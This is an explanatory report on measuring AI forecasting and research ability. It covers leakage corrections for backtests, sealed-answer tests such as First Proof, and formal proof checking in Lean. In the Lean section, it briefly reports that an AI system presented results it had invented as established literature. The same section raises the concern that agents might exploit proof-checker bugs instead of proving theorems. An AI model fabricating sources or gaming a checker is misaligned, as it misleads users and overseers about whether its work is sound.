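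Difference in differences compares the model under test with a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Testers measure how much each model's error rises from the earlier questions to the later ones, then subtract the second model's rise from the tested model's. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for an example. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, they scored 0.23 and 0.21. DeepSeek's error rose by 0.094 and GPT-5.1's by 0.006, so remembered answers lowered DeepSeek's error on the earlier questions by an estimated 0.088.

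Recency has to affect the clean model and the tested model equally, though the clean model can be less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions to leakage, but DeepSeek also had more background on late 2024, so part of the 0.088 advantage may come from general knowledge of the period. Most often, the comparison fails because the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent information, which makes the leakage look larger than it is. Leakage can also be hidden if the clean model benefits more than the tested one.

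The ideal clean model would be the same model trained without the later text, but developers do not provide one, and outsiders can only build small substitutes. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of models on text up to each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest had 4 billion weights and came close to ordinary models of similar size, though it was behind on several tasks. The leading models are much larger, so Zhang and Stadie use existing models with earlier cutoffs, chosen to resemble the tested model on questions that neither could have seen.

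### Testing the methods on planted answers

To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated the outcomes, while the other copy received the same articles with the outcomes removed, leaving only the background. They randomly varied the number of articles per question from 0 to 64.

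With no articles, the two copies' Brier scores were practically the same. One article stating the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well, with 7 of 10 predictions inside the observed intervals. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the articles.

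The regression-discontinuity estimate showed a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff for the copy with the answers, and 0.012 for the other copy. It detected the leakage but overstated it. The true gain averaged only 0.024 per question, so correcting the model's score by the full jump would have removed about twice as much as it should. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy that read them became more inclined to answer "no" to everything, which did little harm on the earlier questions but made its answers worse on the later ones, where "yes" was more common.

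This result came from one model given a short period of extra training. Results from Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch with test questions planted in their data, suggest that the basic effect is general. Planting 16 copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and planting 256 copies raised it by about 40.

### What the methods find in leading models

Tests on real models have mostly found no significant effect. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that have later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' cutoffs. In another test, five models did better on questions settled before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After the researchers subtracted the change for GPT-5, their matched clean model, they found no significant sign of leakage. When they used the much older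 GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as one would expect from a control that is too weak.

These null results do not show that the models are free of leakage. The tests could reliably detect inflation only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.11, and the improvement from 16 planted articles was about 0.04. The July 2025 test also could not detect leakage that was equal before and after that date.

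GPT-5.5 was the exception. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with such forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The same comparison at dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048, so the result is larger than the noise, but not by a wide margin. It also depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

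The December jump is hard to reconcile with Jia's estimate that GPT-5.5's knowledge of economic data ends in June 2025. Perhaps the model's training data covers news events up to a later date than monthly statistics.

The methods also detected leakage in two older models on LiveCodeBench, where researchers had already documented contamination. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher just before its cutoff than just after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. But these jumps did not yield usable corrected scores for the whole benchmark. The correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on how the trend was extended backwards, so even its direction was uncertain.

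### Removing leaked claims before the forecast

Testers can also try to keep the leaked information out of a forecast by telling the model to ignore it, but this works only partly. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, which closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on questions from before and after their cutoffs. The same kind of instruction barely changed GPT-5's accuracy on past economic facts.

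*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that checks each claim behind a forecast. One model searches for pages from before the forecast date and drafts an answer with a list of supporting facts. A second model estimates when each fact first became public, searching further if the date is doubtful. If any fact is too recent, the first model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. The final forecast comes from a prompt containing only the question and the facts that passed.

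The researchers measured leakage as the share of a forecast's reasoning, weighted by influence, that rests on facts from after the forecast date. To find a fact's influence, they reran the forecast with different subsets of the facts and averaged how much the forecast changed when that fact was included. The table gives this share and the Brier score for 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs.

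| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Same, with claims checked but no search | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search, claims unchecked | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Compared with unchecked search, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83–89% and worsened the Brier score by 0.003–0.015. On 827 questions settled after every model's cutoff, 2.7–4.2% of the reasoning still rested on later facts found through search, compared with 17–19% for unchecked search. El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live searches with frozen, dated copies of the web, which would keep later facts out of the search results.

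The cost in accuracy varied much more in three specialised tests with Qwen3.5-35B. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Date instruction only | Unchecked search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 | 0.724 | 0.613 |
| Predicting basketball players' salaries | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.695 |
| Predicting US Supreme Court decisions | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.818 |

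Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in score relative to unchecked search to leakage. This fits the share rankings, where the model had been using its knowledge of the COVID-19 pandemic. But the checks can also remove legitimate evidence. In June 2019, a forecaster could have known that the maximum salary for a basketball player with Kevin Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. A week later, Durant signed a contract worth $41.06 million a year. The model cited the $39.9 million figure when given only the date instruction, but TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. Much of TimeSPEC's error therefore came from failing to use a fact that was already public.

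A model may also rely on remembered answers when all the facts it cites predate the cutoff. In one of the share rankings, TimeSPEC's facts contained nothing from after December 2019, but it still put the vaccine maker Moderna first and came close to the correct order. It gave Moderna's recovery during 2019 as the reason. The ranking may have followed from the facts, or the model may have picked facts to support an answer it remembered. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length referred to later events in only about 1% of their explanations, yet showed a larger gap between old and new questions than other models did. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes training a model to avoid later evidence in the first place, but this too leaves the memory in its weights.

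### What carries over to scientific questions

Scientific questions rarely have a crowd forecast, but the two estimation methods do not require one. They work with any score that has a fixed range, including pass or fail, as the programming results show. The formula changes for pass-or-fail scores. If a model would solve a fraction *p* of problems without recall and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, the inflation is *w*(1 − *p*). A recall probability of one half then gives half the gain of perfect recall, instead of three-quarters.

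Dates are a bigger problem because, as with the trial registry, the official date of a result can be much later than its first appearance. If testers use the later date, some outcomes they count as unseen were already in the training data, which makes the jump at the cutoff harder to detect. TimeSPEC has a similar difficulty because it depends on establishing when a fact became public. That is easy for a signed contract but much harder for the view that a class of chemicals damages the liver, which may develop over many papers.

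Many fields also have too few questions to detect small inflation. The smallest inflation a test can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested for leakage in forecasts of US economic growth, using 50 quarters of data. Leakage would have had to change the forecast error by about 9–13% for the test to detect it reliably, but the estimated changes were only a few per cent.

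They had more success measuring memory directly. They gave models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Small "clean" models, trained only on earlier text that could not have contained most of the answers, reached an AUC of up to 0.64, apparently by associating certain periods with strong or weak growth. Against the usual baseline of 0.5, this would have looked like memory. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than a clean model on the same questions. Testers could do the same with drug trials or chemical assays, provided that clean models are capable enough in the field for a fair comparison. This would show whether a model remembers the outcomes, but not how much to correct its score. Zhang and Stadie recommend prospective tests whenever it is practical to wait for the outcomes, since a model cannot remember results that did not exist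 when it was tested.

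## What do tests with sealed or future answers show?

Testers don't have to correct for remembered answers if they ask questions whose answers the model cannot have read. They can use prospective tests, whose outcomes do not exist yet, or sealed-answer tests, whose answers the testers know but nobody has published. Both cost far more per question than a backtest, so most are small, and chance can affect their results as much as leakage affects a backtest.

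### Running the test

The two kinds of test follow the same steps:

1. Fix the questions and the scoring rule.
2. Freeze the model version, the prompt and any tools, such as web search.
3. Record every answer with a time stamp.
4. Keep the answer key sealed, or wait for the outcomes.
5. Score every question, including those the model did not answer.
6. Compare the score with a simple baseline and with experts who faced the same questions.

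The order matters because each step takes away a choice that testers could otherwise make after seeing how the model did.

Fixing the questions beforehand makes it possible to calculate a success rate. Outsiders cannot do this from AI companies' announcements, which report the open mathematical problems that their models solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on a fixed list of 68 open problems collected from the work of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. AI had already settled several well-known conjectures by then. The low score does not contradict those successes, because it applies to one budget and to problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty.

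A sealed answer key needs checking too, because readers can't look for its mistakes. FrontierMath, an older benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, keeps most of its problems private. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites Epoch AI's review of 350 of them, which found errors in 42%. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12. Sealed answers may also be available to a company whose models are being tested. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

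### First Proof's pilot, February 2026

Mathematicians often prove small results on the way to a larger one and publish them all together months later. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on such results before they are published. For the first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted encrypted answers at the same time and released the key about a week later. The encryption hid the answers from models with web search and committed the mathematicians to them before anyone sent in an attempt.

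Choosing the questions also risked leaking them into training data. The authors tested about 20 candidates on Google's and OpenAI's models to find the models' limits, and a company that keeps such conversations might train on them. They turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, public models produced a confident proof for each of the ten questions in the organisers' own runs, and two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two, the ninth question. A sketch of the proof for the first question was in an archived copy of an author's website, although the models still could not complete it. Leading experts in these fields had therefore failed to notice that two of their ten answers were partly public.

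Other participants ran their own attempts, which made the results hard to interpret. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five proofs from an unreleased model likely to be correct. The model was still in training that week, and it solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Staff also suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The results therefore show what a changing model and its developers could achieve together, not the success rate of any model that a mathematician could use. OpenAI acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

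Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. They therefore took over both the testing and the grading for the next batch.

### The June and October batches

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
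| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees, four categories | Expert referees, numerical scores that can be negative |
| Best result under the organisers' control | 2 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. They then tried their problems on several leading models under those terms. After this screening, the organisers dropped two candidates because a model's reply pointed to published work from which the answer followed. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers chose. A human expert checked each contributor's proof.

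The organisers ran each system on a new rented computer, with one attempt per problem and a limit of 24 hours. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to plan a proof, check it and try again. They gave the solutions random animal names, and two or three referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it.

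Referees placed each proof in one of four categories, from essentially flawless to rejected. A proof passed if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix its errors without a second review, though some proofs were still borderline. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, got six or seven answers correct, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five.

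ProofCouncil also shows why testers must score every item. Errors in the connection to OpenAI left it without an answer to the sixth problem. Leaving the problem out would raise a score of six out of ten (60%) to six out of nine (67%), but a user would still have had no proof for that problem. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by the harness's developers, the run cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to the OpenAI model.

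Contributors to First Proof recorded how long they had taken to solve their own problems, although the test did not give mathematicians the same time limit as the AI systems. One problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. An AI system solved it within the 24-hour limit, with a different approach that impressed the referees. Another, in geometry, had taken one mathematician about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress on it. How long a problem took a human expert was therefore a poor guide to whether these systems could solve it.

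A sealed answer can still be closely related to work the model has read. For one June problem, Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a conjecture about Möbius bands that he had settled in a published paper. He worded it so that no result in the paper would apply directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his published argument, and two of them did not cite the paper. This is a real ability, since adapting known arguments is a large part of ordinary research. But a score on such a problem is weak evidence of how a system would perform on one with no closely related published work.

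First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits the work it uses). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Wrong proofs could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero.

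Negative scores discourage guessing. Suppose a proof scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a blank scores 0. If the proof has probability *p* of being right, submitting it scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is above 0 only if *p* is above one half. A system that can judge its own work should therefore hold back any proof that is more likely wrong than right. Without the penalty, it could submit every proof without lowering its score, and the referees would have to find the mistakes.

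First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and released the results on 14 October, after 30 reviewers had met to grade them.

| System | Main model | Correct | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | n/a |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | n/a |
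| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, answered only five problems, three of them correctly, and left the other five blank. Counting only correct answers gives those blanks the same score as wrong proofs, although wrong proofs would have taken referees time to read. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of its submissions contained major errors.

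Correct proofs were not always usable. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and reviewers' average score for exposition was negative for about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions.

### What ten problems can show

If the ten problems were a random sample from a larger collection, ProofCouncil's score of nine would give a 95% interval of about 60% to 98% for its success rate on that collection. The intervals would be 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored seven, and 0% to 28% for Humanize, which scored zero. The batch is good evidence that ProofCouncil was far better than Humanize on this kind of problem, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often either would succeed.

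The result is much weaker evidence that ProofCouncil was better than GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, so there were only two or four problems that one solved and the other didn't. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to ProofCouncil would happen by chance at least a quarter of the time.

The organisers chose questions with short proofs and clear statements, and in June they chose ones that the screening models had failed to solve, so the problems are not a random sample of research mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues said in February that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They added that finding the right questions and building new theories, which they did not test, are at least as much a part of research as proving things. A high score on pure mathematics also does not show that a model can predict a drug's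 effects, which no argument on paper can settle.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, according to First Proof's press release, but the problems, the scoring and the underlying models had all changed. The ten October problems could have been easier for AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two batches into one success rate. AI progress is still the more likely explanation for most of the rise since February, because scores went up while the permitted proofs became longer.

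A sealed set can be used only once. After the organisers published the October solutions, the developers of another harness, Ansatz, ran it on the same problems offline and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. Readers of that score have to trust that the harness had no access to the answers and that the grader would notice a faulty proof. First Proof avoids this by writing new problems for every batch, with the next due in January 2027. The February authors estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year.

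### Predicting which research idea will work

Laboratory experiments that nobody has written up yet are another source of unpublished answers. In June 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas in AI research would work better (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older ideas with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

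Their largest test, which was not sealed, used 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. At least one idea in each pair was published after the model's cutoff. The system picked the better idea in 77% of pairs. Without the extra training, leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

For a sealed test, the researchers obtained 35 ideas from an earlier study in which specialists had run the experiments but released nothing online. They paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to improve on and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 (63.6%).

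Whether that beats guessing depends on how much a score from 33 pairs could vary by chance. A common formula for a 95% interval around a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 21/33 and *n* = 33, the centre is 0.622 and the margin is 0.156, so the interval runs from about 47% to 78%. It includes 50%, the score for tossing a coin. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time.

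The interval also includes 77%, the score on published pairs, so the sealed test can't show whether the system's skill disappeared, fell or stayed the same on unpublished ideas. If the true accuracy were about 64%, a test would need roughly 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of ruling out guessing. The experiments behind the 35 ideas took an average of 103 hours each, so 100 pairs would take more than 10,000 hours of skilled work.

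A coin toss may also be too easy a baseline. Every pair contained a new idea and an established method, so if most new ideas fail, a forecaster who always picks the established method will beat 50% without reading the descriptions. A better baseline would be the more accurate of two rules, always picking the new idea or always picking the established method.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with people on 45 of the published pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the system. This comparison is also imprecise, because the system's interval is about 50% to 77%. The specialists did no better than chance, which shows that experts find the task hard. It also makes them a weak standard, so beating them does not establish that a forecaster is good enough to rely on.

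### Forecasting results as papers appear

Testers can get new answers more easily by asking about results that are just coming out. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a test and asked them to predict the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved on it. In the strictest version, called streaming prediction, they collected 79 results from 52 papers immediately after release and recorded the models' forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers.

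GPT-5 missed the reported score by an average of 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web. Always guessing the average of the 79 scores would have missed by 25.5 points, even with the advantage of using an average that nobody knew beforehand. The forecasts are clearly informative, but an error of 14 points is large, equal to the difference between a model that gets 70% of a test right and one that gets 84%. Park and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to decide which tests are worth building, not to replace the tests.

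The results were already online when GPT-5 made its forecasts in the streaming test, so the test used unseen answers rather than future ones. It depended on the search tool not finding them. In the main experiments, the researchers first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. For the streaming test, they allowed web search again but discarded any forecast if the search had retrieved the target paper.

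GPT-5's error without search was almost the same on results from 2023–24 (14.7 points), results from 2025 (14.8) and the streaming set (15.0). If it had been recalling published scores, it should have done worse on the newest ones. Recall therefore seems to matter much less here than for Fezzi's cancer trials, where scores fell sharply on newer cases, possibly because a trial has a distinctive design and a widely reported outcome, while a benchmark score is one number in a table among thousands. Testers can't assume that a drop measured in one field will be the same size in another.

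The 79 results also amount to fewer than 79 independent tests, because several came from the same paper and are probably correlated. GPT-5's average error was 9.3 points on the 23 forecasts in which it reported more than 50% confidence, but with so few forecasts, the questions could have been easy by chance.

### New datasets and old knowledge

Scientists often want to estimate a number, such as the strength of a concrete beam, from a few measurements. In *Variable names provide priors* (November 2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues compared five language models with conventional statistical models on this task. They used 20 datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and biomedicine. Six came out after the training cutoffs of all five language models.

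Each model received the same worked examples, with inputs and correct answers, and then predicted the answers for new cases. The researchers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Examples given | Language models, median R² | Conventional models, median R² |
|---|---|---|
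| 0 | −0.335 | n/a |
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.081 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

With five examples, the language models had the lower percentage error on all 20 datasets, including the six new ones. If the two groups were equally likely to lead on any dataset, the language models would have a 1 in 64 chance of leading on all six new ones. Six datasets can be enough to show which group is ahead when the results all agree, but not how large its lead would be in another field. With 100 examples, the two groups were about level.

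The researchers also looked for the source of the advantage. When they removed the names of the variables and left only the numbers, the language models' median R² with five examples fell by 0.343, nearly its full value. Attaching the names to the wrong columns lowered it almost as much. The models were apparently using general knowledge, such as the fact that a thicker beam carries more load, which is the kind of knowledge a tester wants to measure. The models still needed the examples, because without any they did worse than always predicting the average.

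This makes the approach promising where data are scarce, such as for a new class of compounds with only a handful of laboratory results. It could fail when a compound breaks the usual rules of its class, because general knowledge will then push the prediction in the wrong direction. The researchers created such conflicts artificially with tasks based on physical formulas, and the models moved towards the examples only gradually as contradicting ones accumulated.

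### Waiting for real outcomes

None of these tests had to wait for events to happen. Fezzi's test on cancer trials from after the training cutoffs didn't either, because the outcomes were already in the registry when the models made their forecasts. A fully prospective test of drug-trial forecasts would record predictions for trials that are still running, as ForecastBench does for general questions.

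A test that uses future answers has to specify when it will end, because early stops are over-represented at first, as they are in a backtest limited to trials that have already ended. Suppose a tester registers forecasts for 100 trials that are all due to finish in three years, and 25 of them will stop early, at a steady rate. After one year, about eight have stopped and none has finished. At that point, a forecaster who predicted that every trial would stop early has been right every time, and one who predicted that every trial would finish has been wrong every time. By the end of the third year, the first forecaster is right on 25 trials and the second on 75. The tester can avoid this bias by asking whether each trial will have stopped early by a particular date.

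The choice of outcome matters as much as the date. A model's good record of predicting whether trials finish does not carry over to predicting whether agencies approve the drugs. Approval also depends on when the company applies and what else it submits, so forecasting it tests knowledge of companies and regulators as well as medicine.

In live medical care, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients as likely to get worse, and 40 of them would do so without extra treatment. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent half of those cases, only 20 patients get worse, and the warnings appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%.

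A hospital can measure the model's accuracy by running it silently, recording its forecasts without showing them to staff. Good results in a silent test do not guarantee that patients will benefit, because staff may ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones. To find out whether the model helps patients, the hospital has to show the forecasts to some staff and not to others, preferably chosen at random, and compare what happens to the two groups of patients. The groups should usually be separate doctors or clinics, since a doctor who learns something from the model can also use it when treating comparison patients. The comparison also needs enough patients to detect a difference in the harm being studied, which can be a very large number if the harm is rare.

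### Long waits and short-lived models

Waiting longer before scoring a forecasting test lets researchers collect more outcomes and test the questions that matter most, such as whether patients live longer. But developers replace models quickly. First Proof's organisers got two correct proofs from public models in February 2026, and eight months later one system produced nine. A forecasting test begun in February and scored in October would have given reliable results, but for models that few mathematicians would still choose.

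Even tests on recent data can be limited to older models. Ma and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 so that they could find six datasets newer than every model's cutoff. By the time their study appeared in November 2026, First Proof had tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Using newer models would have left fewer datasets, or none, that were certainly unseen.

One solution is to keep using the model that passed the test. Users can store a copy of an open-weight model and run it for as long as the question matters. On research mathematics, however, choosing an open-weight model currently means giving up a lot of ability. The October reviewers found the open-weight system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Users of a model that runs only on its developer's computers depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

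Sealed-answer tests are faster because the answers already exist. First Proof took 12 days from the start of testing to the published results, after about two months of finding and refereeing problems. Testers can combine sealed tests with forecasting by asking each new model version the same pending questions, with the same prompt, and recording its forecasts. When the outcomes arrive, they can score every version that answered before then. In the meantime, a short sealed test of each new version would show whether it had become worse at the task. The newest version will always have the shortest record, so some of the trust in it has to come from checking its individual answers.

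## When can a proof checker, an experiment or a source settle the answer?

An external check tests an individual answer without relying on the model that gave it. A proof checker can settle a mathematical question, an experiment can settle many questions about chemicals and cells, and a document can settle what a rule requires. The main difficulty with all three is making sure the check answers the question the user asked.

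### How Lean checks a proof

Most AI systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts have to read them for mistakes, as First Proof's referees did. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that human graders found only 13 of 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems (6.5%) meaningfully correct. The project started with 700 conjectures listed as open, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, partly because some of the answers were already in the literature.

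A model can instead write its proof in a formal language that a computer checks. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, holds a large body of already verified mathematics that new proofs can build on.

A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. Each step must either close a goal or replace it with others. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the first step uses the definition of "even" to write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. The goal is now to find a whole number *k* for which 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. The next step sets *k* = *m* + *n*, which leaves the goal 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and a rule of arithmetic closes it. Lean accepts the proof because no goals remain. If the step had set *k* = *m* − *n* instead, no valid step could have closed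 the next goal.

Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which closes any goal without a proof. A finished proof can't contain one. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) looked at failed attempts by their AI system at Google DeepMind. For several problems, the best drafts depended on placeholders that the system described as established results from the literature, but the researchers found that it had made those results up. A reader of a prose proof might have trusted such a reference, but Lean does not accept a reference in place of a proof.

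The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, does the final check. It tests only whether each step follows from Lean's rules and axioms, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. But users have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

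The usual protection against bugs in a proof checker is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

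The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. The formal statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including Lean's kernel and con-leche, accepted the proof.

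Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked the proof on the University of Waterloo's computers. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein began writing a readable account with the help of AI models. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. The result can already be used by anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who want to understand the proof have much more work to do.

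Checking a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that quickly ran out of memory. The proof compiled on a machine that Anthropic lent, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How often AI systems find such proofs

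The table gives success rates on fixed lists of open problems, counting only proofs that passed a Lean check. The OEIS (Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences) contains many unproved conjectures.

| Problems | System | Solved | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | A few hundred dollars per problem | May 2026 |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | About $10 per solution | May 2026 |
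| The same 492 conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | At most $50 per attempt | August 2026 |
| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) | At most $300 per attempt | September 2026 |

Tsoukalas and colleagues built AlphaProof Nexus. The August result comes from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which gave general-purpose models the same conjectures and only a few simple tools. The best model solved 44 of 100 randomly chosen conjectures, with a limit of $200 per attempt.

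The success rates depend heavily on how people chose the problems. Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention, and 47% of them concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references. The 353 Erdős statements were the ones that volunteers had translated into Lean by then, including parts and variants of problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For their own list of 68, Bloom chose problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

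Most of the money is spent on failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. They also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures for more than $220,000.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a large set of results that OpenAI released that month.

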